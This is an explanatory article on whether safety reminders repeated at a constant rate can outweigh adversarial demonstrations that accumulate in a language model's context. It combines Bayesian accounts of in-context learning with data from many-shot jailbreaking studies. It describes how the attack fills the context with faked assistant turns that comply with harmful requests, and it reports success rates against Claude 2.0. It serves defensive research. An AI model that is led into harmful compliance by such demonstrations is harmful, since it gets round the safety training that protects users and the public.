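# Can reminders repeated at a constant rate outweigh evidence that accumulates in a language model's context?

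## What is the question, and why does it matter whether reminders are fixed in number or constant in rate?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set by training, and on its context, which is all the text it reads before writing its next words. Developers train models to behave in certain ways, such as declining requests for help with a crime, but a long context full of examples of the opposite behaviour can lead a model to depart from that training. One common remedy is a reminder, which is text that the developer or the surrounding software adds to the context to restore the wanted behaviour. The question is whether reminders can outweigh examples of unwanted behaviour as those examples accumulate. The answer may depend on whether the number of reminders stays fixed or grows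 with the context.

### Contexts, roles and examples

Developers measure a context in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model's context window is the most text it can take in at once. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, compares it to a "working memory" in its *Glossary*. At the start of 2023, a typical window held about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, according to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024). Several current Claude models have windows of a million tokens, and 200,000 tokens is about 500 pages, according to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* Each message and reply stays in the context, so the context grows linearly with the number of turns, according to Anthropic's *Context windows*.

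Chat models read their context in labelled parts. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) describes the system, user and assistant roles that almost all of these models accept. Text in the system role normally comes from the developer, and models are trained to treat it as authoritative. Text in the user role comes from the person talking to the model and may contain anything. The assistant role holds the model's side of the conversation, but someone with programming access can also add text to this role that the model never produced. The attacks discussed here rely on this.

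Models pick up behaviour from examples in their context. Stanford AI Lab describes this in-context learning as performing a task just by conditioning on examples of inputs and outputs, with no change to the model's parameters (its weights). Each example, a request together with a reply, is called a demonstration or "shot". *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) describes a harmless case. The researchers gave a model sentences about finance labelled "Positive", "Neutral" or "Negative", but shuffled what the labels meant, so good news for a company might be labelled "Negative". With enough examples in its context, the model labelled new sentences by the invented rule.

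### How evidence adds up

When the labels are shuffled, the examples in the context conflict with what the model learned in training. Bayesian probability theory gives a way to weigh the two. A simpler version of the task has only two labels and two hypotheses, which are that the labels have their ordinary meanings or that someone has swapped them. In the Bayesian account of in-context learning, a hidden hypothesis like these, about what kind of text or speaker the context comes from, is called a "concept".

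Suppose a reader gives the swapped rule a probability of 1% before reading any examples. This is the prior, equivalent to odds of 1 to 99. The first example pairs a sentence about rising profits with "Negative". The chance of seeing that label is, say, 90% if the labels are swapped and 10% if they are ordinary, since people who label data make mistakes. These two figures are the likelihoods, and their ratio is 9. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by this ratio, which gives odds of 1 to 11, or a probability of about 8%. This is the posterior, and it serves as the prior for the next example.

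Multiplication becomes addition if one takes logarithms. The log odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities, in units called nats. Each example here adds ln 9, or about 2.2 nats:

| Examples with swapped labels | Odds for the swapped rule | Probability | Log odds (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% | −4.6 |
| 1 | 1 to 11 | 8% | −2.4 |
| 2 | 9 to 11 | 45% | −0.2 |
| 3 | 81 to 11 | 88% | +2.0 |
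| 4 | 729 to 11 | 99% | +4.2 |

The probability rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off, while the log odds rise by the same amount in every row. The steps are equal because the examples are independent given the rule, meaning that a reader who knows the rule learns nothing about one label from another. The probability of seeing them all is then the product of their separate probabilities, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. Twenty copies of one example would not count as twenty examples, which matters for reminders because they often repeat the same words.

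The same bookkeeping applies to unwanted behaviour. Let a stand for the initial log odds against it, d for the nats that each demonstration of it adds, and N for the number of demonstrations. If each of R reminders takes away r nats, the log odds of the unwanted behaviour to the wanted one are

dN − a − rR.

The crossover point is the number of demonstrations at which the unwanted behaviour becomes the more likely one. In the table, a is 4.6, d is 2.2 and there are no reminders, so the sum passes zero at the third demonstration. Experiments are needed to show whether real models combine evidence in this way, and whether d stays the same from the first demonstration to the thousandth.

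### Many-shot jailbreaking

Many-shot jailbreaking is the best-studied conflict between training and context. The attack fills a model's context with demonstrations of an assistant doing what it should not do, such as answering a dangerous question, so that the model stops behaving as its safety training intended. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) found that the attack failed on Claude 2.0 with 5 demonstrations and worked consistently with 256.

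Researchers measure such attacks in two ways. One is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers under attack. It is easy to understand, but it can miss an increase in the chance of a harmful reply. If that chance rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand, a test with a hundred requests would almost certainly show a success rate of zero both before and after the rise.

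The negative log-likelihood reflects the change, falling from 13.8 to 9.2 nats in this example. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a particular reply, so a lower value means a likelier reply. Anil and colleagues preferred it for tracking how an attack strengthens, and found that it falls as a power law in the number of demonstrations. It is close to the log odds but not identical. For a yes-or-no question, the negative log-likelihood of the wanted answer minus that of the unwanted one is exactly the log odds of the unwanted answer. For longer replies, it covers only one of the many wordings a model might choose, so Ackerman and Panickssery treat it as a proxy for success.

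### A fixed number or a constant rate

Reminders are fixed in number if their total stays the same as the context grows. The standard example is a system prompt. Claude's apps use one at the start of every conversation, as Anthropic's *System prompts* explains, and it remains one text however long the conversation lasts. A single warning at the end of the context is also a fixed number. Reminders are constant in rate if their total grows in proportion to the context, for example with one every k turns or every k tokens. If R is the number of reminders and N is the number of demonstrations, a fixed number means that R stays constant as N rises, while a constant rate means that R = ρN, where ρ is the number of reminders per demonstration.

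Software for AI agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps, lets developers either fix the number of reminders or repeat them at a constant rate. Pydantic's *System Reminders* documents a tool meant to counter "instruction fade", in which a model drifts from its initial guidance during a long run. A developer can have the tool add a reminder at every tenth request to the model and keep each copy in the context, so a run of 200 requests ends with 20 copies. If the developer limits the reminder to one use, the run ends with one copy.

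A 50-token reminder in every 1,000 tokens takes up 5% of the context at any length, or 50,000 tokens in a full window of a million, while a single system prompt's share shrinks towards zero as the context grows. A developer would want good evidence that the extra copies have an effect before adding them, and a result about one system prompt cannot provide that evidence.

The phrase "fixed reminders" is ambiguous because "fixed" can describe the wording, the total or the spacing. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call their single safety demonstration fixed because they use the same text against every attack. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) restated the user's goal only twice, at turns 4 and 7 of a conversation, though the even spacing could suggest a constant rate. Over a hundred turns, the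 same design could mean two reminders in total or one every three turns, which makes 33, and these would count very differently in the Bayesian sum.

Some defences combine fixed and constant-rate reminders. *Self-Reminder-MT*, a defence that *TRACE* (2026) uses as a baseline, puts one safety reminder in the system message and wraps every user turn in another, so its score does not separate the effects of the two. *DIAL* (2026), a study of methods for steering a model's style and content, separates them by comparing conversations that state an instruction only in the first turn with conversations that restate it in every turn.

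Counting the reminders that the software sends can also overstate how many are in the model's context. By default, Pydantic's tool shows each reminder to the model for a single request and then hides it, which Pydantic says "adds recency". Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* describes a similar feature for reminders that would otherwise accumulate, in which the software adds a new copy after each step and the model receives only the newest. *BayesBench* (2026) does the same with its simulated users, using an instruction that lasts for one message and never enters the conversation's history. These reminders are sent at a constant rate, but the context never holds more than one copy, so they count as a fixed number in the sum above, with R equal to 1, though that copy is always recent.

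The reminder rate also needs a unit. Anil and colleagues sent their whole fake dialogue as a single message, so a reminder on every user turn would mean one reminder for 256 demonstrations. That rate is constant per turn, but per demonstration it is one in 256, and it would fall further if an attacker with a larger context window added more demonstrations. To hold ρ steady against this attack, the software would have to insert reminders inside the message itself.

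### Reminders that instruct and reminders that demonstrate

A reminder can state the wanted behaviour, as a warning does, or demonstrate it, as an example of an assistant refusing a harmful request does. Anil and colleagues tried both against prompts with 205 adversarial demonstrations. Refusal examples at the start of the prompt lowered the attack success rate from 61% to 54%. Written warnings at the start and the end lowered it to 2%. The comparison changes both the type of reminder and its position, because only the warnings also appeared at the end.

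Reminders that are refusal examples probably carry different weight from reminders that are instructions. A refusal example has the same form as an adversarial demonstration but the opposite content, so a reasonable first guess is that one roughly cancels the other. An instruction has no matching demonstration. If it arrives in the system role, the model has been trained to give it authority, and a single sentence could count as much as a great many demonstrations. Anthropic's advice to developers is closer to a rule about which message to follow than to a tally of evidence: system messages take precedence over user messages when they conflict, and later system messages take precedence over earlier ones.

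Practice has been shifting from examples towards instructions. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, reported in July 2026 that adding examples to a system prompt is no longer best practice for models such as Claude Fable 5. His notes concern everyday work with a coding agent, so they don't show which kind of reminder resists an attack better.

### Three possible answers

The evidence may always outweigh the reminders eventually. Anil and colleagues cite a 2023 theoretical result by Wolf and colleagues that, if language models do Bayesian inference over their context, some sufficiently long prompt can elicit any behaviour the model is capable of. Training results are consistent with this, at least for the models of 2024. When Anthropic trained a model to refuse prompts that looked like many-shot jailbreaks, this "merely delayed the jailbreak". On this view, adding more reminders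 delays the crossover point but doesn't remove it. The theoretical result, as Anil and colleagues summarise it, leaves open what happens when a developer adds reminders as fast as the prompt grows.

The outcome may instead depend on whether reminders exceed a threshold rate. Reminders are also evidence, and if each one keeps its weight, adding them at a high enough rate as the context grows could offset the opposing demonstrations indefinitely. Below the threshold, the model would still eventually abandon the wanted behaviour, but above it, doubling the length of the context would leave that behaviour at least as secure as before. The practical problem would then be to find how many demonstrations one reminder can offset.

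Alternatively, the position of a reminder may matter more than the number of reminders. Chen and colleagues put their one refusal demonstration after the harmful request, at the end of the context, and report that this substantially reduces the attack success rate. They attribute the effect to strength, because a clear refusal triggers a concentrated correction inside the model while the harmful demonstrations push it only diffusely. But if the effect comes from the refusal's position, moving a reminder should change a model's behaviour more than copying it does, and one reminder that the software keeps at the end could work better than hundreds scattered through the earlier text.

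## Do language models treat their context as evidence in a Bayesian way?

The log-odds sum assumes that a model combines demonstrations and reminders as a Bayesian reader would. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) explains why a model trained only to predict the next word might do this. Later experiments support part of the explanation but also show that real models discount old evidence, are sensitive to order and weigh instructions inconsistently.

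### Hidden concepts

The explanation starts from a simplified picture of training text, in which each document has a hidden concept, drawn at random, that determines which words are likely to follow others. In short biographies, for example, a name is usually followed by a nationality and then an occupation. The model is not given the concept, so it can predict well only if it infers the concept from the words so far.

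The best possible prediction is then an average over concepts, weighted by their posterior probabilities:

P(next word | context) = sum over concepts of P(next word | concept, context) × P(concept | context).

Suppose a context reads "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was", and there are only two possible concepts, one in which nationalities follow names and one in which occupations do. If the nationality concept has a posterior probability of 80% and gives "Polish" a probability of 90%, while the occupation concept gives it 5%, the predicted probability of "Polish" is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 73%.

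More examples shift the weights. Xie and colleagues compare each rival concept with the prompt concept, the one that generated the examples. Let rₙ be the natural log of the ratio of the rival's likelihood to the prompt concept's, averaged over n examples. Bayes' rule multiplies the rival's relative weight by exp(n × rₙ). If rₙ settles at −0.5, the rival keeps about 0.7% of its original relative weight after 10 examples and 0.005% after 20. Once every rival has shrunk this way, the average contains effectively only the prompt concept, and the model performs the task. Here −rₙ plays the same role as d in the log-odds sum.

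### When examples fail to identify the concept

A list of examples is odd text by the standards of the training documents. Biographies rarely jump from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi", and such a jump could happen to be less improbable under a wrong concept than under the right one. Xie and colleagues therefore require the examples to carry enough information to outweigh the jumps. For every rival concept, their distinguishability condition is

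KL₁ + KL₂ + … + KLₖ > ε_start + ε_delim.

Here k is the number of tokens in an example. Each KL term (a Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average log ratio of the probabilities that the prompt concept and the rival assign to a token, when the prompt concept generates the text. The two ε terms bound the error from the start of an example and from the separator between examples. With invented figures of 0.2 nats per token and a total error of 1.5 nats, ten-token examples satisfy the condition and five-token examples don't. If the condition holds, the model's most likely answer becomes the right one as the number of examples grows without limit.

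If the examples don't distinguish the correct explanation well enough from a rival, more examples may never rule that rival out. The resulting error is limited because a rival that is hard to distinguish makes similar predictions. Xie and colleagues proved that, under a smoothness assumption, this error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/k, where k is the length of each example, so longer examples help where additional ones might not. This suggests that a reminder's length and content could matter as well as the number of copies, though the theorem concerns examples, not instructions.

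### The GINC experiments

To test the theory, Xie and colleagues built an artificial dataset called GINC. They generated its text with five hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between unseen states and emit a token at each step. Each model served as one concept, and together the models produced 1,000 documents with about 10 million tokens. The researchers trained small networks on these documents, then gave them prompts with up to 64 examples, each 3 to 10 tokens long.

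Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, as the theory predicts, but stayed flat when the training documents came from only one concept. In-context learning also failed when the training text contained every possible transition between tokens but no concepts, which indicates that variety alone isn't enough to produce it.

The networks still fell short of the ideal predictor. With 64 examples of ten tokens and a vocabulary of 50, a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) with 4 layers reached 60% accuracy, and one with 16 layers reached 85%. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one step at a time, reached 96%. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40%, which the theory doesn't explain.

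### What the theory implies for a prior

Suppose that after training, an unwanted concept has a probability of one in a billion, so a is about 20.7 nats. If each demonstration adds half a nat of evidence for the concept, 42 demonstrations make it more likely than the alternative. Further training that makes the concept another thousand times less likely adds 6.9 nats to a, so an attacker needs about 14 more demonstrations. Enough evidence will overcome any prior above zero, provided that new evidence stays as strong and continues to favor the same concept.

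A prior of exactly zero would be different, because no amount of evidence could raise it. In the GINC experiments, in-context learning failed for concepts absent from training. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) found that small transformers can behave like a Bayesian that gives weight only to tasks seen in training, or like one that spreads its prior over the whole family those tasks came from. More varied training tasks favoured the second, but at intermediate variety, longer training brought back the first. A zero prior would be hard to rely on in a chat model, because its training text contains many kinds of speaker, including people who give harmful answers.

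The theory also assumes that all the examples share one concept. A context that alternates between harmful demonstrations and reminders breaks this assumption. Besides "a harmful assistant" and "a safe assistant", a Bayesian reader might consider "an assistant that is sometimes harmful" or "an assistant that ignores reminders". The log-odds sum compares only the first two.

### Does training produce Bayesian predictions?

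*What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) explains why next-word training should lead towards Bayesian prediction. If the data come from a hidden task drawn from a prior, the true probability of the next token given the earlier ones is the average of its probabilities under each possible task, weighted by the posterior probability of that task. Training penalises a model by the negative log-likelihood of the actual next token, and this penalty is lowest on average when the model outputs the true probabilities. Unlimited data, a large enough network and perfect training would therefore produce the Bayesian predictor, which real training only approximates.

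Transformers can approximate Bayesian prediction very closely. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained one small transformer on coins that land heads either 20% or 80% of the time, and another on coins with any bias. They tested both on the same sequences from 20% and 80% coins. Over 256 predictions, the first model's total loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second's, close to the 2.290-bit advantage that Bayesian calculation gives for its better prior. When the researchers changed the source partway through a sequence, other transformers trained only on unchanging sources kept updating as if it had not changed, as a Bayesian with the same training would.

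These networks had at most 26 million parameters and 64 symbols. Nobody knows the true posterior for ordinary language, and *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) argues that earlier studies therefore could not distinguish Bayesian computation from learned rules of thumb. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) similarly points out that Xie and colleagues' result was not proved for arbitrary prompts. Experiments with large language models therefore often use tasks with a known correct answer, such as predicting coin flips.

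### Exchangeability

A sequence is exchangeable if reordering it leaves its probability unchanged. Independent flips of a coin with a known bias are exchangeable. So are flips of a coin with an unknown bias, even though each head makes another head more likely. *Deep de Finetti* (2023) explains Bruno de Finetti's theorem that any exchangeable process behaves as if someone first drew a hidden parameter and then used it to draw each item independently.

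A simple Bayesian learner that treats examples as independent therefore ignores their order. In the log-odds sum, ten reminders at the start of a context count the same as ten spread evenly through it. If order changes a language model's answer, the sum is at least an incomplete description of how the model uses its context.

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tests the martingale property, a consequence of exchangeability. The paper uses the example of a drug trial with results for 50 of its 100 patients. A model could predict the result for patient 51 directly, or first generate results for patients 51 to 99 and then predict the result for patient 100. The generated results add no new information, so the two predictions should agree on average.

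Falck and colleagues had six models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4, continue sequences generated by simple random processes. After 50 yes-or-no observations, most models stayed within the Bayesian range for 25 more steps, with GPT-4 the main exception, but deviations became more frequent over 100 steps. With bell-curve data, every model except GPT-3.5 deviated clearly. The researchers conclude that in-context learning isn't Bayesian.

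That conclusion holds for exact Bayesian inference on exchangeable data. For reminders, it may be enough for evidence in the context to move the log odds by roughly the right amount, which is a weaker requirement. The test also makes a model continue from its own output, so small errors can build up over a long sequence.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, measured how much the deviations increase prediction loss. They gave two Qwen2.5 models 256 random symbols and compared the next prediction with the Bayesian one, after mixing 1% of a uniform guess into the models' predictions. With two possible symbols, the excess loss was 0.020 bits for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.011 bits for the 14-billion-parameter model. On multiple-choice questions, reordering the examples changed the probability of the correct answer by a standard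 deviation of only 0.016. They traced much of the order effect to positional encoding, the signal that marks each token's position. When they reset this signal within each example, the variation due to order fell by a factor of 21.

Order can matter more when the evidence is an argument in words. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that conviction rates in a simulated trial dropped sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence. Telling the models to use Bayes' rule didn't remove the effect. This drop would make sense if the models partly average evidence instead of adding it up, in which case a weak reminder could reduce the effect of a strong one.

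### Why order can carry information

Real text need not be exchangeable, because order matters in stories and arguments. For example, "ignore the previous instruction" means something different after the instruction than before it. Aswadi and colleagues describe a weaker kind of exchangeability, in which the probability of a sequence depends on its first item and on how often each item follows each other item. Under that rule, a reminder followed by a harmful reply would be different evidence from a harmful reply followed by a reminder. The first pair might suggest an assistant that disregards reminders.

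In a task where the first example had a special meaning, Chlon and colleagues found that resetting the positional signal raised the negative log-likelihood of the right answer from 0.12 to 0.66 nats, because the model had been using order correctly. Models can also learn when to ignore order. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) reports that, in a task with independent trials, shuffling the earlier trials barely changed the predictions of models fine-tuned to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. Order effects therefore count against a Bayesian account only where order carries no information, and order often carries information in a conversation.

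### Coin flips and the discounting of old evidence

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, asked models to predict a coin flip and measured the probabilities they gave to "heads" and "tails". Without examples, every model favoured heads. Listing earlier flips moved the predictions towards the coin's real bias. As few as three flips reduced the error substantially, but even 100 didn't remove it entirely.

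They then changed the coin partway through. The first 50 flips came from a coin that landed heads 75% of the time, and the next 50 from one that did so 25% of the time. A standard Bayesian learner who assumes one unchanging coin keeps a running count of heads and tails and gives every flip equal weight. The models switched faster than that. To describe this, the researchers multiplied the old counts by a discount γ before adding each new flip. If γ is 1, nothing fades. If it is below 1, the total weight of the evidence can never exceed 1/(1 − γ) flips, however long the list. The last column applies this formula to the discounts that Gupta and colleagues fitted:

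| Model | Fitted γ | Maximum weight, in flips |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | 0.31 | 1.4 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.88 | 8.4 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 3.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.91 | 11.2 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 8.2 |

Instruction tuning seems to have made older coin flips lose weight faster in Gemma and Llama but more slowly in Mistral. Even in Mistral-7B-Instruct, a flip 50 places back has less than 1% of the weight of the newest one. If reminders faded at this rate, a single early reminder would soon have almost no effect, and a repeated one would matter mainly through its latest copies. Old demonstrations would fade too.

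These figures probably don't carry over directly to many-shot jailbreaking. If a model discounted older demonstrations at a constant rate, their effect would level off after a few dozen, but Anil and colleagues found that the effect continues to follow a power law over hundreds. The coin in this experiment also changed, so discounting old flips was sensible.

Discounting old evidence can itself be Bayesian when the source may have changed. Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, trained transformers and other networks on sources that switch without warning. The networks learned to predict as if they were inferring when each switch had happened. Genewein and colleagues argue that such switches are characteristic of natural language. This would explain why Gupta and colleagues' language models quickly stopped using old evidence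 after a switch, while Feder and Urbanke's transformers, trained on sources that never change, kept using it.

The size of the update also varies between models. *BayesBench* showed 100 flips, one per conversation turn, to seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The smaller models' answers often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger models' answers often moved too far towards 0% or 100%. The answers also depended on whether the flips arrived one by one or in a single message, especially for the smaller models. A value of d or r measured on one model, or in one format, may therefore be wrong for another.

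Gupta and colleagues also examined attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. The attention to a group of flips barely correlated with how closely the model's estimate matched the Bayesian one (0.02 for one group and −0.03 for the other). So a fall in a reminder's share of attention doesn't by itself show that the reminder has lost its influence.

### Stated facts and observed examples

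Instructions are harder to fit into the Bayesian account than examples. Gupta and colleagues told models how often a coin lands heads. Models without instruction training still assigned heads a probability of about 60 to 80%, whatever the stated rate. Instruction-trained models did somewhat better, mostly when the stated rate was 0% or 100%. The researchers conclude that examples outweigh such statements.

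*Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) shows that the weight a language model gives a statement can depend on how the question is asked. Nine open-weight models received a stated rate and then evidence against it. The study used two questions with the same correct answer under Bayes' rule. No amount of evidence changed the answer to one question, while for the other the stated rate counted as much as 54 observations. Larger models were no closer to the correct weighting than smaller ones.

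This means that r may not be a single number for a reminder written as an instruction. A model might keep following the same sentence after any number of demonstrations for one kind of user request, but stop after a few dozen for another. Written reasoning made the weights more regular. When a model first wrote down how many outcomes of each kind it had seen, 64 observations counted as 58 to 67. Its answer then followed the written count even when the count was wrong.

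In Bigelow and colleagues' experiments, evidence from chat-style demonstrations seemed to add to the model's prior in log odds, at least for the personas tested. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 demonstrations of a persona, such as a narcissist answering yes-or-no questions, and sometimes also steered the model by adding a fixed direction to its internal activations. Their formula for the log odds is the sum of a prior, a steering term and a term for the demonstrations. Its predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities at steering strengths left out of the fitting. However, the fitted evidence grows more slowly than the number of demonstrations, whereas independent examples would each add the same amount.

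### In-context learning as gradient descent

A rival account compares in-context learning to gradient descent, the training method that adjusts a model's weights in small steps to reduce its errors. On this view, a transformer's layers make similar adjustments to its activations as it processes its context, while its weights stay fixed. *Context Collapse* (2026) reviews the evidence, much of which comes from transformers trained on linear regression, or fitting a straight-line relationship to data. Von Oswald and colleagues found that such transformers approximate gradient descent, and Ahn and colleagues proved that the best solution in a simplified setting performs one step of it. It is less clear that ordinary language models work this way. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) compared the two processes in LLaMa-7B and found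 that they respond differently to the order of examples and change the model's outputs in different ways.

The Bayesian and gradient accounts can agree, because gradient descent leads to the Bayesian answer in some regression problems, but they can differ about reminders. In a simple version of the gradient account, a model takes a few steps to reduce its average error over all the examples in its context. With one refusal example for every ten harmful demonstrations, the average is the same at any length, so the model's behaviour should settle at a compromise. The two-concept log-odds sum instead predicts growing certainty in one direction or the other as the context gets longer. For a fixed number of refusal examples, the gradient account predicts a shrinking influence, since they make up less and less of the average. In the log-odds sum, their contribution in nats stays the same while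 the demonstrations against them accumulate. The gradient account is harder to apply to written instructions, which contain no example reply from which to compute an error.

An experiment could lengthen the context while holding the ratio of reminders to demonstrations constant. If the model's behaviour levelled off at a mixture of the two behaviours, that would count against the two-concept sum, but not against every Bayesian account. For example, a Bayesian who allows for coins of any bias and sees heads 75% of the time settles on a 75% probability of heads.

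## How quickly do adversarial demonstrations add up?

In the log-odds sum, every adversarial demonstration adds the same d nats. If real models behave this way, doubling the number of demonstrations doubles the evidence that reminders have to offset. If later demonstrations add less than earlier ones, the evidence grows more slowly, which leaves less for reminders to offset. Researchers have fitted several curves to many-shot jailbreaking data. The curves fit about equally well but differ on whether later demonstrations add less.

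### The measurements

Most later work builds on data from Anil and colleagues, who tested five models released in 2023: Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral 7B and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The tasks were requests for harmful help, yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy, and harmless questions paired with insulting answers in the demonstrations. They gave all five models the psychopathy questions, and about 128 demonstrations were enough to make each adopt the trait. Most of the other experiments used only Claude 2.0.

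The number of demonstrations needed depended on the task. Claude 2.0 insulted the user more than half the time after about 8 demonstrations, but needed 256 to do so more than 90% of the time. Requests for harmful help needed more demonstrations. The table gives the attack success rate that Anil and colleagues report for Claude 2.0 on requests involving deception. The last two columns show these rates as log odds and the increase in log odds per added demonstration.

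| Demonstrations | Success rate | Log odds (nats) | Nats per added demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.2% | −4.4 | |
| 16 | 5.9% | −2.8 | 0.21 |
| 32 | 18.4% | −1.5 | 0.08 |
| 64 | 36.7% | −0.5 | 0.03 |
| 128 | 51.2% | 0.0 | 0.01 |
| 205 | 72.7% | +1.0 | 0.01 |

If each demonstration had kept adding 0.21 nats, the success rate would have passed 50% at about 30 demonstrations, but it took about 128. The first row is based on a handful of successes, so the early gains are uncertain, but the other three categories of harmful request also show shrinking gains between 32 and 128 demonstrations. Overall, the log odds in the table rise by a little over one nat each time the number of demonstrations doubles.

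The success rate was still rising at the longest prompts, which were nearly 70,000 tokens. Other members of the team, using their own code, repeated the experiment on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. With 128 demonstrations, Claude 2.0 complied with 31% of the requests, compared with 2% for the most successful attack on it in HarmBench's original tests.

The weight of a demonstration also depends on the request that follows. Demonstrations only from the discrimination category failed to produce harmful answers about deception. A Bayesian reader might take them as evidence only that the assistant makes discriminatory statements, not that it does anything it is asked. So d depends on both the demonstrations and the request, and a single value for a whole model would be a simplification.

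### The power law

Anil and colleagues fitted their main curve to the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of harmful replies, averaged over many requests:

NLL = C × N^(−α) + K.

N is the number of demonstrations, C sets the height of the curve, α sets how fast it falls, and K is a floor that the curve approaches but never reaches. If K is zero, plotting the logarithm of the NLL against the logarithm of N gives a straight line. Its steepness is α, and C sets the height at which it starts.

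Suppose C is 8, α is 0.5 and K is zero. The NLL is 8 nats after one demonstration, 4 after four, 2 after sixteen and 1 after sixty-four, so halving the NLL takes four times as many demonstrations. If training doubles C, the attacker needs 256 demonstrations instead of 64 to bring the NLL down to 1. If training halves α instead, the attacker needs 4,096. If α were zero, extra demonstrations would have no effect.

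Anil and colleagues read the intercept as the chance of a harmful reply before the demonstrations have had any effect, and the exponent as the speed of in-context learning. Raising the intercept delays an attack, possibly beyond the length of the context window, which may be enough for some products. But combining many-shot jailbreaking with other attacks can lower the intercept again. Only a lower exponent, or a higher floor K, would offer protection at every context length.

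The formula goes to infinity at N = 0. Anil and colleagues also tried a bounded version, C × (1 + N/N₀)^(−α) + K, in which the extra constant N₀ keeps the curve finite. It fit the psychopathy results well even with few demonstrations. The researchers acknowledge that the extra constant makes a good fit easier to achieve.

The researchers found the same kind of curve when they tested the base model from which Anthropic made Claude 2.0 on six datasets unrelated to safety, including general-knowledge and logic questions. They take this as some evidence that many-shot jailbreaking uses the same mechanisms as ordinary in-context learning. If so, developers may find it hard to remove the vulnerability without damaging the model's ability to learn from context.

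Anil and colleagues use a simplified model of a transformer to explain why learning would follow a power law. In the model, early layers compress each demonstration into a list of numbers, one part of the attention mechanism averages these lists, and later layers use the average to answer the request. With N randomly chosen demonstrations, the average differs from its long-run value by an error proportional to 1/√N. Errors in opposite directions cancel in the expected success rate, leaving an effect that depends on the squared error, which is proportional to 1/N. The success rate therefore approaches its limit as a power law with an exponent of 1.

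This simplified model averages the demonstrations, whereas the log-odds sum adds up their evidence. More demonstrations make the average more precise, and the success rate approaches a limit that may be below 100%. The researchers left testing whether real models behave this way to future work.

Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had higher exponents on many tasks, so they needed fewer demonstrations. But for an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters, curves that shared one exponent across all sizes and differed only in their floor fitted the results on two standard question sets. They didn't fit the results on the psychopathy questions.

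### What standard training changed

After a chat model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it in two more stages. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate good replies. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own replies and the training process rewards the better ones. Anil and colleagues measured the power law at several points in both stages. The intercept rose, so harmful replies became less likely at the start, but the exponent didn't fall. Reinforcement learning can also change how sharply a model concentrates its probabilities on a few words. The researchers checked for this by adjusting the temperature, which controls that sharpness, and found an effect much smaller than the rise in the intercept.

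Anil and colleagues then trained the model against the attack. The supervised training data contained prompts with up to 10 harmful or harmless demonstrations, always followed by a good reply, and the test prompts contained up to 30 demonstrations. The intercept rose again and the exponent barely changed. Reinforcement learning on attacks of up to 10 demonstrations, using a smaller model from the Claude 2.0 family, had the same result. They also tested defences that change the prompt, but measured only success rates, so the exponents under those defences are unknown.

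The researchers also tested the model from the supervised training on prompts in which every demonstration showed good behaviour, including prompts made entirely of harmless answers to harmful questions. After enough training, these demonstrations no longer made a good reply more likely, because the model had already learned what they showed. A refusal example used as a reminder could likewise teach a well-trained model nothing new. These prompts contained no adversarial demonstrations, though, so a refusal example might still help once such demonstrations have started to change the model's behaviour.

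### A Bayesian scaling law

*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) uses Bayes' rule to derive a different curve. It starts from the same framework as Xie and colleagues, with "tasks" in place of concepts.

With two concepts, the derivation is short. Let π₁ be the prior probability of the unwanted concept and π₂ that of the wanted one. Let P₁ and P₂ be the probabilities that the two concepts give to an adversarial demonstration. Each demonstration multiplies the odds by P₁/P₂. Real demonstrations contain many tokens and vary in how informative they are, so Arora and colleagues add an efficiency factor, written here as q, which multiplies the number of demonstrations. After N of them, the posterior odds are

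(π₁/π₂) × (P₁/P₂)^(qN).

Taking logarithms gives

log odds = ln(π₁/π₂) + N × q × ln(P₁/P₂).

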